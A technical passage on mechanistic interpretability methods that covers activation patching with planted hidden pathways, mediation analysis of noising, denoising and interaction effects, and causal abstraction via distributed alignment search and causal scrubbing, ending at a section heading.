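The simple distance did worse than guessing on the "he" or "she" task in every model. Local principal component analysis, which measures the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby ordinary states, gave almost the same scores. As in the toy network, interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to the natural range. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can activate such a pathway, whereas changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger push.

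Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction, was unreliable across models in the benchmark. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses it to flag a patched activation as pernicious if the distance is above 2 and the patch has a sizeable effect. The default threshold is also a concern. An ordinary sample from a 768-dimensional normal distribution has a Mahalanobis distance of about 28 from the mean, so nearly every full-size activation would exceed the threshold.

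These results also make it less reassuring that a patched state looks ordinary. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the clean ones and similar lengths. But ordinary activations at that position mostly have similarities between 0.997 and 1, so 0.99 is not a demanding standard. The study also includes a better control, in which equally large shifts at the next position had much less effect on the model's stated confidence. That makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but a hidden pathway could still be specific to one position.

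### Clamping what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own test looks at later layers instead of the patched site:

1. For each later feed-forward neuron, record its range over ordinary runs that give the same answer as the patched run, ignoring the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the patched run, and whenever a neuron leaves its range, clamp it to the nearest value inside.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the new answer disappears, and divide this by the typical size of the difference in ordinary runs.

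If the difference is 3 in the patched run and −1 after clamping, and the typical size is 4, the score is (3 + 1)/4 = 1. A harmless divergence that never reaches the later neurons scores 0.

The test did well on the silent, hijack and distributed pathways. Liu and Chen caution that these pathways are partly a sanity check, because they are designed to drive individual neurons outside their ranges. For the silent pathway, clamping does nearly the same thing as switching it off.

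In the in-range pathways, which are the harder case, every neuron keeps an ordinary value and only the combination is new, as when A = 0 and B = 1 in the two-copy network. On the three larger models, clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70. When each layer's activations were first projected onto nearby ordinary states, the scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen's "is" or "are" task. But on the "he" or "she" task the scores were only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, so there is still no reliable test for these pathways.

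Individual results also varied with the hardware. When the researchers repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66. They therefore rely on averages over many configurations.

### Searches that find the wrong mechanism

Hidden pathways are a particular risk when a researcher trains a direction to produce the desired output, because training may favour whichever pathway is easiest to use. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, between 81% and 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the planted units. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen, so a strong natural signal does not always prevent the problem.

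They also ran a restricted search, which excluded the 32 main directions of variation at the patched site and the direction found by the search in the unmodified model. If the excluded directions carried the real signal, the restricted search should rarely have succeeded. On the "he" or "she" task, it still changed 8–26% of answers, and at least three quarters of these successes came mainly from planted pathways. A high success rate after training, even on prompts not used in the search, is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism.

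### Results on unmodified models

The planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. Liu and Chen therefore also applied the clamping test to the original models, and added the name-copying task for all except Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the typical logit difference of an ordinary run.

For standard methods, including full patches, mean-difference patches and unrestricted distributed alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B. Restricted searches in the Pythia models also gave no suspicious results. In Pythia-6.9B, a search that excluded only the largest direction of variation and the direction already found succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, with no suspicious successes. The real signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

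Results differed in Qwen2.5-7B when the search excluded one or four main directions. About 30% of the successes on the "is" or "are" task were then suspicious (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively), as were 12–14% on the "he" or "she" task. All the suspicious successes came from patches at the last token. They involved neurons that are active in ordinary runs but had moved outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen treat these only as candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism and self-repair after clamping could distort the score.

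The low figures for standard methods are encouraging, but they cover only pathways that the test can detect. With planted pathways, the same criterion identified 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they did not. Ordinary patches in these models may therefore still depend on unusual combinations of neuron values that are each within range. The test also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another token.

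### Can researchers keep patches natural?

Resampling gives the patched component a value it actually takes. But Li and Janson point out that any replacement can affect the output in two ways. It deletes information about the current prompt, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. A head that normally carries "Mary" might now carry "Alice" while the rest of the network still represents "Mary", and the conflict could disrupt later layers.

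Matching the source prompt closely to the base prompt reduces such conflicts, since most of the tokens are the same. Close matching is hard for behaviours that don't fit a template. The replacement value also depends on the base prompt, so it may preserve some of the information the researcher wanted to remove.

Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, replaces the component with whichever constant keeps the model's outputs closest to the original ones on average. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

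This extra damage was large on GPT-2 small's name-copying task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. Much of the loss that the other three methods measure may therefore be disruption caused by the replacement.

But optimal ablation can still create a state the network never reaches on its own. In the two-copy network, the best constant for A is 0. This gives the correct output on both inputs but still creates the pair A = 0, B = 1. In a larger network, the best constant might keep the loss low by using a hidden pathway. The method measures how well the network could do without the component's information, not what the component contributes in an ordinary run.

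Grant and colleagues try to keep patches natural by adding a penalty while they train the directions to patch. The penalty increases with the distance between the patched state and the average of ordinary states that have the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller divergences can still activate hidden pathways, and Liu and Chen's results on distance support this. Grant and colleagues also advise researchers to report how far their patches diverge and to test them in several contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows this advice, and for its strongest interventions it interprets only the order of the effects, not their sizes.

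Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in the layers after the patch. They tested this in GPT-2 on the "he" or "she" task, with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. The penalty cut the share of successes that depended mainly on planted units from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The search could therefore usually find the normal mechanism when the penalty discouraged it from using the planted one. The penalty did little for the restricted search, where 92–100% of the remaining successes still came mainly from planted pathways. They have not tested it on larger models.

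## Mediation analysis: direct effects, indirect effects and interaction

Noising and denoising the same component can give very different results. Mediation analysis, the branch of causal inference that divides an effect among the causal paths that produce it, explains why.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug is the treatment, aspirin intake is the mediator, and recovery is the outcome.

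Let a stand for getting the drug and a′ for not getting it. M(a) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes with the drug, and Y(a) is the outcome with the drug. The total effect is Y(a) − Y(a′). To separate the two routes, we need a nested counterfactual, Y(a, M(a′)). This is the outcome for a patient who gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The direct effect is then

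Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)

We can define the indirect effect in two ways, because we can change the aspirin intake either while withholding the drug or while giving it. In a network, a is the clean input, a′ is the corrupted input and M is the activation we patch, so the two definitions correspond to denoising and noising.

Researchers use conflicting names for these quantities. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the denoising effect. The same name refers to the noising effect in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020), the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which applies mediation analysis to transformers. The epidemiologist James Robins calls the two versions "pure" and "total" indirect effects, according to *Identification,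 Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010).

| Formula | In a network | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | Denoising effect | Natural indirect effect (Pearl), pure indirect effect (Robins) |
| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | Noising effect | Natural indirect effect (Andrews and Didelez), total indirect effect (Robins) |
| Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | Direct effect | Natural direct effect, pure direct effect |

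A controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one chosen value for everyone, so it can differ from the natural direct effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only if given the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because this patient would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect is not zero if we fix the aspirin at a normal dose. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because we can't block the direct path by holding a variable constant.

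### What human studies have to assume

Imai and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a free speech issue, and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order version were slightly less tolerant of the Klan on average. The original researchers wanted to know whether the report had this effect by making students more concerned about public order.

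Studies like this usually rely on sequential ignorability, which has two parts:

1. Given the measured background variables, the treatment is independent of the values that the mediator and outcome would take under each treatment.
2. Given the treatment and the same background variables, the mediator is independent of the values that the outcome would take.

Random assignment of the news reports ensures the first part but not the second, because the experiment didn't randomize the students' attitudes. Conservative students might care more about public order and also have more sympathy for the Klan. Imai and colleagues also require positivity, which means that every value of the mediator must be possible under each treatment.

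Randomising both treatment and mediator would not be enough to identify natural direct and indirect effects. Researchers also need cross-world independence, which means that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′) for every value m. This assumption relates a person's outcome under one treatment to the same person's mediator under the other. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) explains that nobody can observe both for one person, because they come from conflicting interventions. Imai and colleagues include the assumption in their version of sequential ignorability, while the textbook lists it separately.

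Andrews and Didelez illustrate the problem with knee surgery. They imagine an unknown gene that makes people walk slowly unless they have surgery, and causes scarring if they do. For a simple numerical version, let half of the population carry the gene:

- Without surgery, carriers walk slowly and everyone else walks normally.
- After surgery, everyone walks normally but carriers have scars.
- Quality of life is 1 for people who walk normally and have no scars, and 0 for everyone else.

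If people had surgery but kept their old walking speed, carriers would score 0 for quality of life and everyone else would score 1, for an average of 1/2. Now suppose that scarring came from an unrelated cause that also affects half of the population. Only people with neither problem would then score 1, and the average would be 1/4. The average after surgery is 1/2 in both cases, so the indirect effect through walking speed, in the noising sense, is 0 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Yet an experiment that randomised surgery and walking speed would give identical results in both.

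The standard formula assumes cross-world independence and gives 1/4 in both cases. Andrews and Didelez also describe bounds that don't require this assumption. For these numbers, the bounds show only that the indirect effect is between 0 and 1/2.

To settle the matter, researchers would need what Robins and Greenland called a "crossover trial without carryover effects", in which they observe each person with the treatment, return everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person without it. This is rarely possible, so according to the textbook, a strict follower of the philosopher Karl Popper would regard mediation analysis as metaphysics.

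### Running both versions

This trial is routine in a network. A researcher can run the model on both inputs, record the mediator each time, and compute Y(a, M(a′)) in one further run. There is no carryover between runs because a forward pass does not change the weights.

For a given pair of prompts, Y(a, m) and M(a′) are both constants, so cross-world independence holds trivially. Sequential ignorability also holds, because the researcher chooses the prompt and sets the activation. Patching produces the combinations of prompt and activation that positivity requires.

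When researchers pool many pairs of prompts, the activation on a corrupted prompt and the model's response to that activation can become dependent again, because both may depend on which names or topics the pair shares. Researchers can avoid this by computing the effect for each pair before averaging. Resample ablation breaks up the pairs, much as the standard formula does in the surgery example, so it can give a different average.

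### The recanting witness

Suppose the drug also changes a patient's blood pressure, which affects both aspirin intake and recovery. To calculate Y(a, M(a′)), blood pressure must have its untreated value where it affects aspirin intake and its treated value where it affects recovery. Causal inference researchers call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. In a human study, measuring blood pressure doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can observe both values for the same patient.

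In a transformer, the residual stream is a recanting witness for every component. An attention head reads the stream, but the stream also continues past the head to later layers, and other heads in the same layer carry information past it too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything that goes around a component its bypass. When a researcher patches a component's corrupted activation into a clean run, the component's output reflects the corrupted stream while the bypass carries the clean one.

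The researcher can compute both versions of the stream, and so can calculate the effect despite the witness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising gives exactly the effect of changing the component's output while the bypass keeps its corrupted value. The remaining difficulty is that later layers combine the component's output with the bypass nonlinearly, so the effect of one can depend on the state of the other.

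### Interaction

Two ordinary runs and two patched runs are enough to measure this dependence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction as

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

The first two terms are the noising effect, and the last two are the denoising effect with its sign reversed. It follows that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The total effect is the sum of the denoising effect, the direct effect and the interaction. The interaction is positive if the component has a larger effect when the rest of the network is processing the clean input, and negative if it has a smaller effect in that case.

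For the two-copy network, let X = 1 be the clean input, X = 0 the corrupted input and A the component to patch. The table also shows the results of replacing "or" with "and" or with ordinary addition.

| Output | Clean run | Clean run, A set to 0 | Corrupted run, A set to 1 | Corrupted run | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
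| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With "or", corrupting A doesn't change the output because B is still 1, but restoring A is enough to restore the output, so A is sufficient but not necessary for it. With "and", corrupting A destroys the output, but restoring A doesn't restore the output while B is 0, so A is necessary but not sufficient.

Both patched states in the table are outside the two-copy network's natural range, so the interaction depends on how the network responds to unusual combinations of activations. The same may be partly true of language models.

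Pearl's patient is an example of "and", assuming that aspirin does nothing without the drug. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) give another in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Clownfish are all born male, and one adult male in a group becomes female. The group of males produces the female, but there are no offspring unless both are present, so the males' effect on offspring is entirely interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele use such cases to argue that interaction, which researchers often treat as a nuisance, can be informative about a biological process.

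Vaidyanathan and colleagues also recommend studying interactions in neural networks, but describe the noising effect as containing an interaction that the "pure" denoising effect lacks. This description depends on treating the corrupted run as the baseline. If we swap the labels of the two inputs, the noising and denoising effects also swap, with their signs reversed, while the interaction stays the same. The effect originally called noising would then be the pure one. "No treatment" is a natural baseline in medicine, but when comparing two prompts, often neither is. The difference between the two effects is therefore more informative about the network than the claim that the interaction contaminates one of them.

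Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the difference between noising and denoising to classify connections in a circuit. Noising finds all the inputs to an "and" gate but can miss inputs to an "or" gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both find inputs whose effects add. They therefore label a connection "and" if only noising finds it, and "or" if only denoising does. The two searches must be equally strict, or an additive connection might pass one threshold and fail the other.

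### When interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × K

Here δM is how much the component's output differs between the two inputs, and δB is how much its bypass differs. K is the largest curvature of the later computation, in any direction, within the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs.

For example, suppose the output is (component + bypass)², and changing the input moves the component from 0 to 1 and the bypass from 0 to 2. The denoising effect is 1² − 0² = 1, and the noising effect is 3² − 2² = 5. The interaction is the difference between them, 4, which equals the change in the component (1) times the change in the bypass (2) times the second derivative of the square (2). If the output were linear in the sum, the second derivative and the interaction would both be zero.

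The interaction is also zero if the change in input doesn't affect the component or doesn't affect its bypass. More generally, it is zero whenever the effects of the two changes add. The limit suggests that similar prompts should produce small interactions unless the later computation is very sharply curved.

To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads in several models by their noising effects and again by their denoising effects. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was much higher when the two prompts were similar:

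| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Name copying | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| Name copying | New names, with none repeated | 0.509 |

Correlations on the last two tasks were even lower in larger models, at 0.15 for name copying in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for choosing a later year in GPT-2 XL. These figures cover every head, including many with almost no effect, so part of the disagreement may be in how those heads are ranked.

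These results help explain why some early work could ignore interaction. In 2020, Vig and colleagues found that the noising and denoising effects of attention heads were nearly equal on a test of gender bias, and they assumed no interaction. Given this comparison, and because their corrupted prompts changed only one pronoun, such as "she" to "he", the assumption was reasonable for those prompts. But on a gender-bias task from the same study, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.603 in GPT-2 small, so the assumption is worth checking even on closely related data.

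Interaction is also rare in compiled transformers, whose weights come from a human-written program instead of training. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits because they already know the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them, for any component or pair of inputs. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects add. A method that works well on these programs may therefore do worse on a trained model.

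### Why both rankings miss important heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of name-copying prompts. Each clean prompt repeats one name, while its corrupted version uses the same template with new names and no repeats. The table shows effects in logits for five of the 144 heads, numbered by layer and position within the layer.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Rank | Noising effect | Rank |
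|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the correct name | 2.58 | 1 | 0.29 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Copies the correct name | 1.09 | 2 | −0.47 | 142 |
| 8.6 | Directs attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 133 | 1.21 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Detects the repetition | 0.02 | 19 | 1.08 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Detects the repetition | 0.00 | 63 | 0.54 | 5 |

Ranking by the noising effect undervalues heads that copy the name, because other heads can make up for much of the loss when one of them is corrupted. It also moves four backup heads from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th.

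Ranking by the denoising effect has the opposite problem. Nine of the 26 heads in the published circuit detect the repeated name or help to do so. All nine are in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one is by denoising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that these heads depend on other heads being active at the same time, and that a corrupted prompt with no repeated name gives them nothing to detect. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain the correct name either, so later heads can't copy that name when one early signal is restored. Restoring the output of head 9.9 has a large effect because that output already carries the name.

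Choosing more similar prompts would reduce the interaction but would hide other components. If the two names swap places, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agree, but all four induction heads, including 5.5, fall outside the top 26 in the noising ranking. This is probably because the swapped prompt also repeats a name, so much of the heads' output stays the same.

### Patching several components

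A head's interaction shows that its effect depends on the rest of the network, but doesn't identify which part. Three of the four backup heads have negative interactions, yet their effects hardly change when the main name-copying heads are ablated. Another head, 10.2, has a small interaction of −0.07, but its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 after the same ablation. Researchers have to patch several components together to find such relationships.

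Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set of components is the sum of two things:

- the noising effect of each component on its own
- a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components

In the two-copy network, noising A and B together lowers the output by 1, whether the output is "or" or "and". Noising A or B alone lowers it by 0 for "or" and by 1 for "and", so the cross-interaction is +1 for "or" and −1 for "and". These signs are the reverse of those for A's own interaction in the earlier table.

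For a circuit of 26 heads, the theorem gives more than 67 million cross-interactions, which is too many to measure, and the heads' separate effects may poorly predict their combined effect. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing a later year, for instance, ablating one feed-forward layer lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

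An experiment on the name-copying circuit gave a more surprising result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of different groups of heads with their corrupted values:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The heads outside the circuit evidently help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is about −2.5.

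Researchers often measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it. Here that test gives the 1.44 in the second row, which measures the other heads' contribution while the circuit is working. The test would not detect that these heads have the opposite effect when the circuit is not working.

### What a component's share can mean

Researchers often want to say that a component accounts for some percentage of an effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes a similar aim in epidemiology, where Robins and Greenland asked what fraction of a total effect is due to a given causal pathway. A common measure, the "proportion mediated", is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Shellenberger (2024) warns that it can exceed 100% or be negative when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

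Interaction can make shares misleading even when no effect is negative. In the two-copy network, noising gives A and B a share of 0% each, while denoising gives them 100% each. If the output is instead the "and" of A and B, noising gives each 100% and denoising gives each 0%. Both methods give each unit 50% only when the output adds the two. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* notes that a total effect divides into direct and indirect parts in linear models but not in general.

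Each of these percentages still has a clear meaning if the researcher specifies the experiment. A noising share is the fraction of the total effect that disappears when only that component gets its corrupted value. A denoising share is the fraction that returns when only that component gets its clean value. Neither kind of share needs to sum to 100% across components, so if one head has a denoising share of 60%, the shares of the others need not sum to 40%.

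Choosing how to define direct and indirect effects is harder with more mediators. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* considers two mediators, the first of which affects the second. The effect through the first mediator alone has eight versions, depending on how the researcher sets the other routes. Researchers can choose versions of the direct and indirect effects that add up to the total effect. But one earlier method used versions that generally don't add up to the total effect and divided each by their sum, so its percentages were not shares of the total effect.

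Researchers can make the shares add up to 100% by patching components one after another and crediting each with the further change it causes, but the result then depends on the order. If the output is "A or B", corrupting A and then B gives A 0% of the credit and B 100%, and reversing the order reverses the credit. The Shapley value from game theory averages over both orders and gives each unit 50%. It also gives each unit 50% if the output is "A and B" or "A + B", so it can't distinguish these cases, although noising and denoising can.

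## Causal abstraction: matching a network to an algorithm

Mediation analysis can show how much a component affects an output, but not what the component computes. Causal abstraction tests the fuller hypothesis that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The algorithm is a small causal model, and it correctly summarizes the network if matching interventions on the two give matching results.

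### Two maps and one equation

Geiger and colleagues define the relation with two maps. The first, τ (tau), translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The second, ω (omega), translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i)

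A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. For the algorithm to be a causal abstraction of the network, both procedures must give the same result.

In constructive abstraction, the version closest to ordinary activation patching, each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of units. The groups don't overlap, and the researcher ignores any units left over. For each group, a function maps the group's activations to values of the variable. These functions determine τ, and ω follows from τ. For example, an intervention on the network translates into do(V = 1) if τ maps the network states compatible with the intervention onto exactly the algorithm states in which V is 1.

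Every simplification of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. When a researcher drops a variable, its direct causes become direct causes of whatever it affected.

### Why it suits deterministic systems

The equation compares outcomes one intervention at a time, and in a deterministic system each outcome is a single state. Nothing has to vary by chance, which is why Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their basic definitions. The method also doesn't infer anything from statistical independences, so the failure of causal faithfulness doesn't affect it. The researcher proposes the algorithm's causal graph, then checks whether the results of interventions match it.

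Nobody can run every possible intervention on a large network, and it is often unclear what an arbitrary activation would mean. Researchers therefore usually restrict the test to interchange interventions, another name for patching from a source input. The patched activations are then translated into the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the source input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, this translation fails and the proposed alignment is wrong.

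Probability is used only to summarise many tests. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source inputs are always identical, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy at reproducing the algorithm's answers.

### Testing the two-copy network

Take the algorithm "V = X, Y = V", which copies the input once and outputs the copy. It gives the same answers as the two-copy network on both inputs. To find out whether it also describes the inside of the network, we can align V first with unit A alone and then with A and B together:

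| Base X | Source X | Y in the algorithm | Y after patching A | Y after patching A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Aligning V with A matches three of the four pairs, for an IIA of 75%. The third pair fails because B still carries the base input. Dropping B from the causal model shows the problem, because X then replaces B as a direct cause of Y, leaving "A = X, Y = A or X". An algorithm with that extra arrow from X to the output would match all four pairs with V aligned to A alone.

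An IIA of 75% is only 25 points above what an idle unit, C = X with no arrow to Y, would score. Two of the four pairs have the same base and source, so their patches change nothing. The idle unit would match on both and score 50%.

Aligning V with A and B together matches every pair, but this test is easy to pass because the network just repeats the source run. A harder test needs an algorithm with several variables, so that patching one leaves the others at their base values.

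Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares the two. Suppose the base input is (triangle, triangle), (triangle, square) and the source input is (square, triangle), (triangle, triangle). The answer is "false" for both. But if the first variable takes its source value and the second keeps its base value, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer should be "true", which a network would get wrong if it repeated either run.

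Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 base-source pairs, and 531,441 combinations in which each variable has its own source. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

### Distributed alignment search

A trained network may not give each variable its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network that computes "P and Q" to show how this can mislead a researcher. It has two hidden units:

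- H1 = 0.94P − 0.34Q
- H2 = 0.34P + 0.94Q

The network answers "true" if H1 + H2 is above 1.8. Suppose the algorithm stores P in one variable and Q in another, and we align these with H1 and H2. The base input is P = 0, Q = 1, and the source input is P = 1, Q = 1. Giving the first variable its source value should change the answer to "true". The hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94) in the base run and (0.60, 1.28) in the source run. Patching H1 gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

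The network stores P and Q separately, along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden units back by 20 degrees turns the base state into (0, 1). Replacing the first number with the source's 1 gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28). These add up to 1.88, so the answer is now "true", as the algorithm requires.

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically:

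1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many rotated coordinates each variable should get.
2. For a random base and source input, the researcher computes the algorithm's output when one or more variables take their source values. This is the target.
3. The network runs on the same inputs. The current rotation matrix turns both sets of activations into new coordinates, and the source's values replace the base's in the coordinates assigned to those variables.
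4. The inverse rotation turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the network finishes its run.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the target more probable, leaving the network's weights alone.
6. After many repetitions, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent instead of a slow search through possible groups of neurons, and it allows one neuron to contribute to several variables. In a network trained on a hierarchical equality task, it found an alignment with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

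It also reached 100% on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in a single word, and the algorithm had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the aligned activations could be split into separate representations of the two words, so that part of the model's state held both words and not yet the relation between them. The activations for the equality task could not be split this way. A perfect score therefore does not by itself show that a network has computed the relation in the algorithm.

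### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a related test that Redwood Research introduced in 2022, changes a network's activations in ways that should not matter under a given hypothesis. The researcher replaces each supposedly relevant activation with its value on another input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, and supposedly irrelevant activations with their values on random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

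Suppose a researcher thinks the two-copy network uses only A. Scrubbing then replaces A's value with its value on another input with the same X, which changes nothing, and replaces B's value with its value on a random input. The output is still 1 when X = 1 but is wrong half the time when X = 0, so the scrubbed network is right on 75% of runs. If the researcher instead thinks both units carry X, scrubbing changes nothing and the network is always right.

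In this example, scrubbing and interchange interventions reject the same mistaken hypothesis because both create the mixed state A = 0 and B = 1. Scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve performance, whereas interchange interventions also make swaps that should change the output in a specific way. Neither test penalises unnecessary parts of a hypothesis, so both still give a perfect score if we add the idle unit C to the hypothesis that A and B carry X.

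### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is only one kind of alignment map. The general definition allows any map that is reversible, meaning that each network state has its own description in the new coordinates and the researcher can always convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. Under five assumptions, some map aligns any network with any algorithm for its task:

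1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that clearly produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a place in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

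Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for untrained transformers if we ignore rounding. The theorem covers all interchange interventions, including those whose source run itself contains an interchange intervention.

As before, the two-copy network's output function is Y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), which computes "A or B". Suppose we align the network with the wrong algorithm, "V = X, W = X, Y = V and W". The network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs but disagree when a patch makes the copies differ. We can remove the disagreement by choosing which network state represents each pair of values of V and W.

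| V and W | Network state (A, B) | A + B | Y in the network | Y in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the ordinary states. The other two arise only when a patch mixes ordinary states, and we can map those mixtures to any unused states that give the desired answer. Every interchange intervention then agrees with "V and W", although the network computes "or".

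No linear map could do this. Under a linear map, the network states for (0, 1) and (1, 0) would add up to the state for (1, 1). Their totals of A + B would then add up to 2, but the algorithm requires both totals to be 0.

The general proof applies the same idea to every layer in turn:

1. Give each ordinary state a label made of as many numbers as the layer has neurons, chosen so that any one of the numbers is enough to identify the state. This is possible because the ordinary states are countable and the real numbers are not.
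2. Assign one position in the label to each variable. The number there identifies the state, and through it everything the algorithm has computed so far, so the variable's value can be looked up.
3. A patch replaces some of these numbers with numbers from a source's label. The mixed label belongs to no ordinary state, but it still contains enough information to determine what the algorithm would output.
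4. Send each mixed label to an unused network state that gives this output. There are always enough, because small changes to a state that clearly favours an output don't change the output.

The alignment map therefore performs the algorithm's computation itself, because choosing where to send each mixed label requires already having the algorithm's answer.

### Alignments with networks that can't do the task

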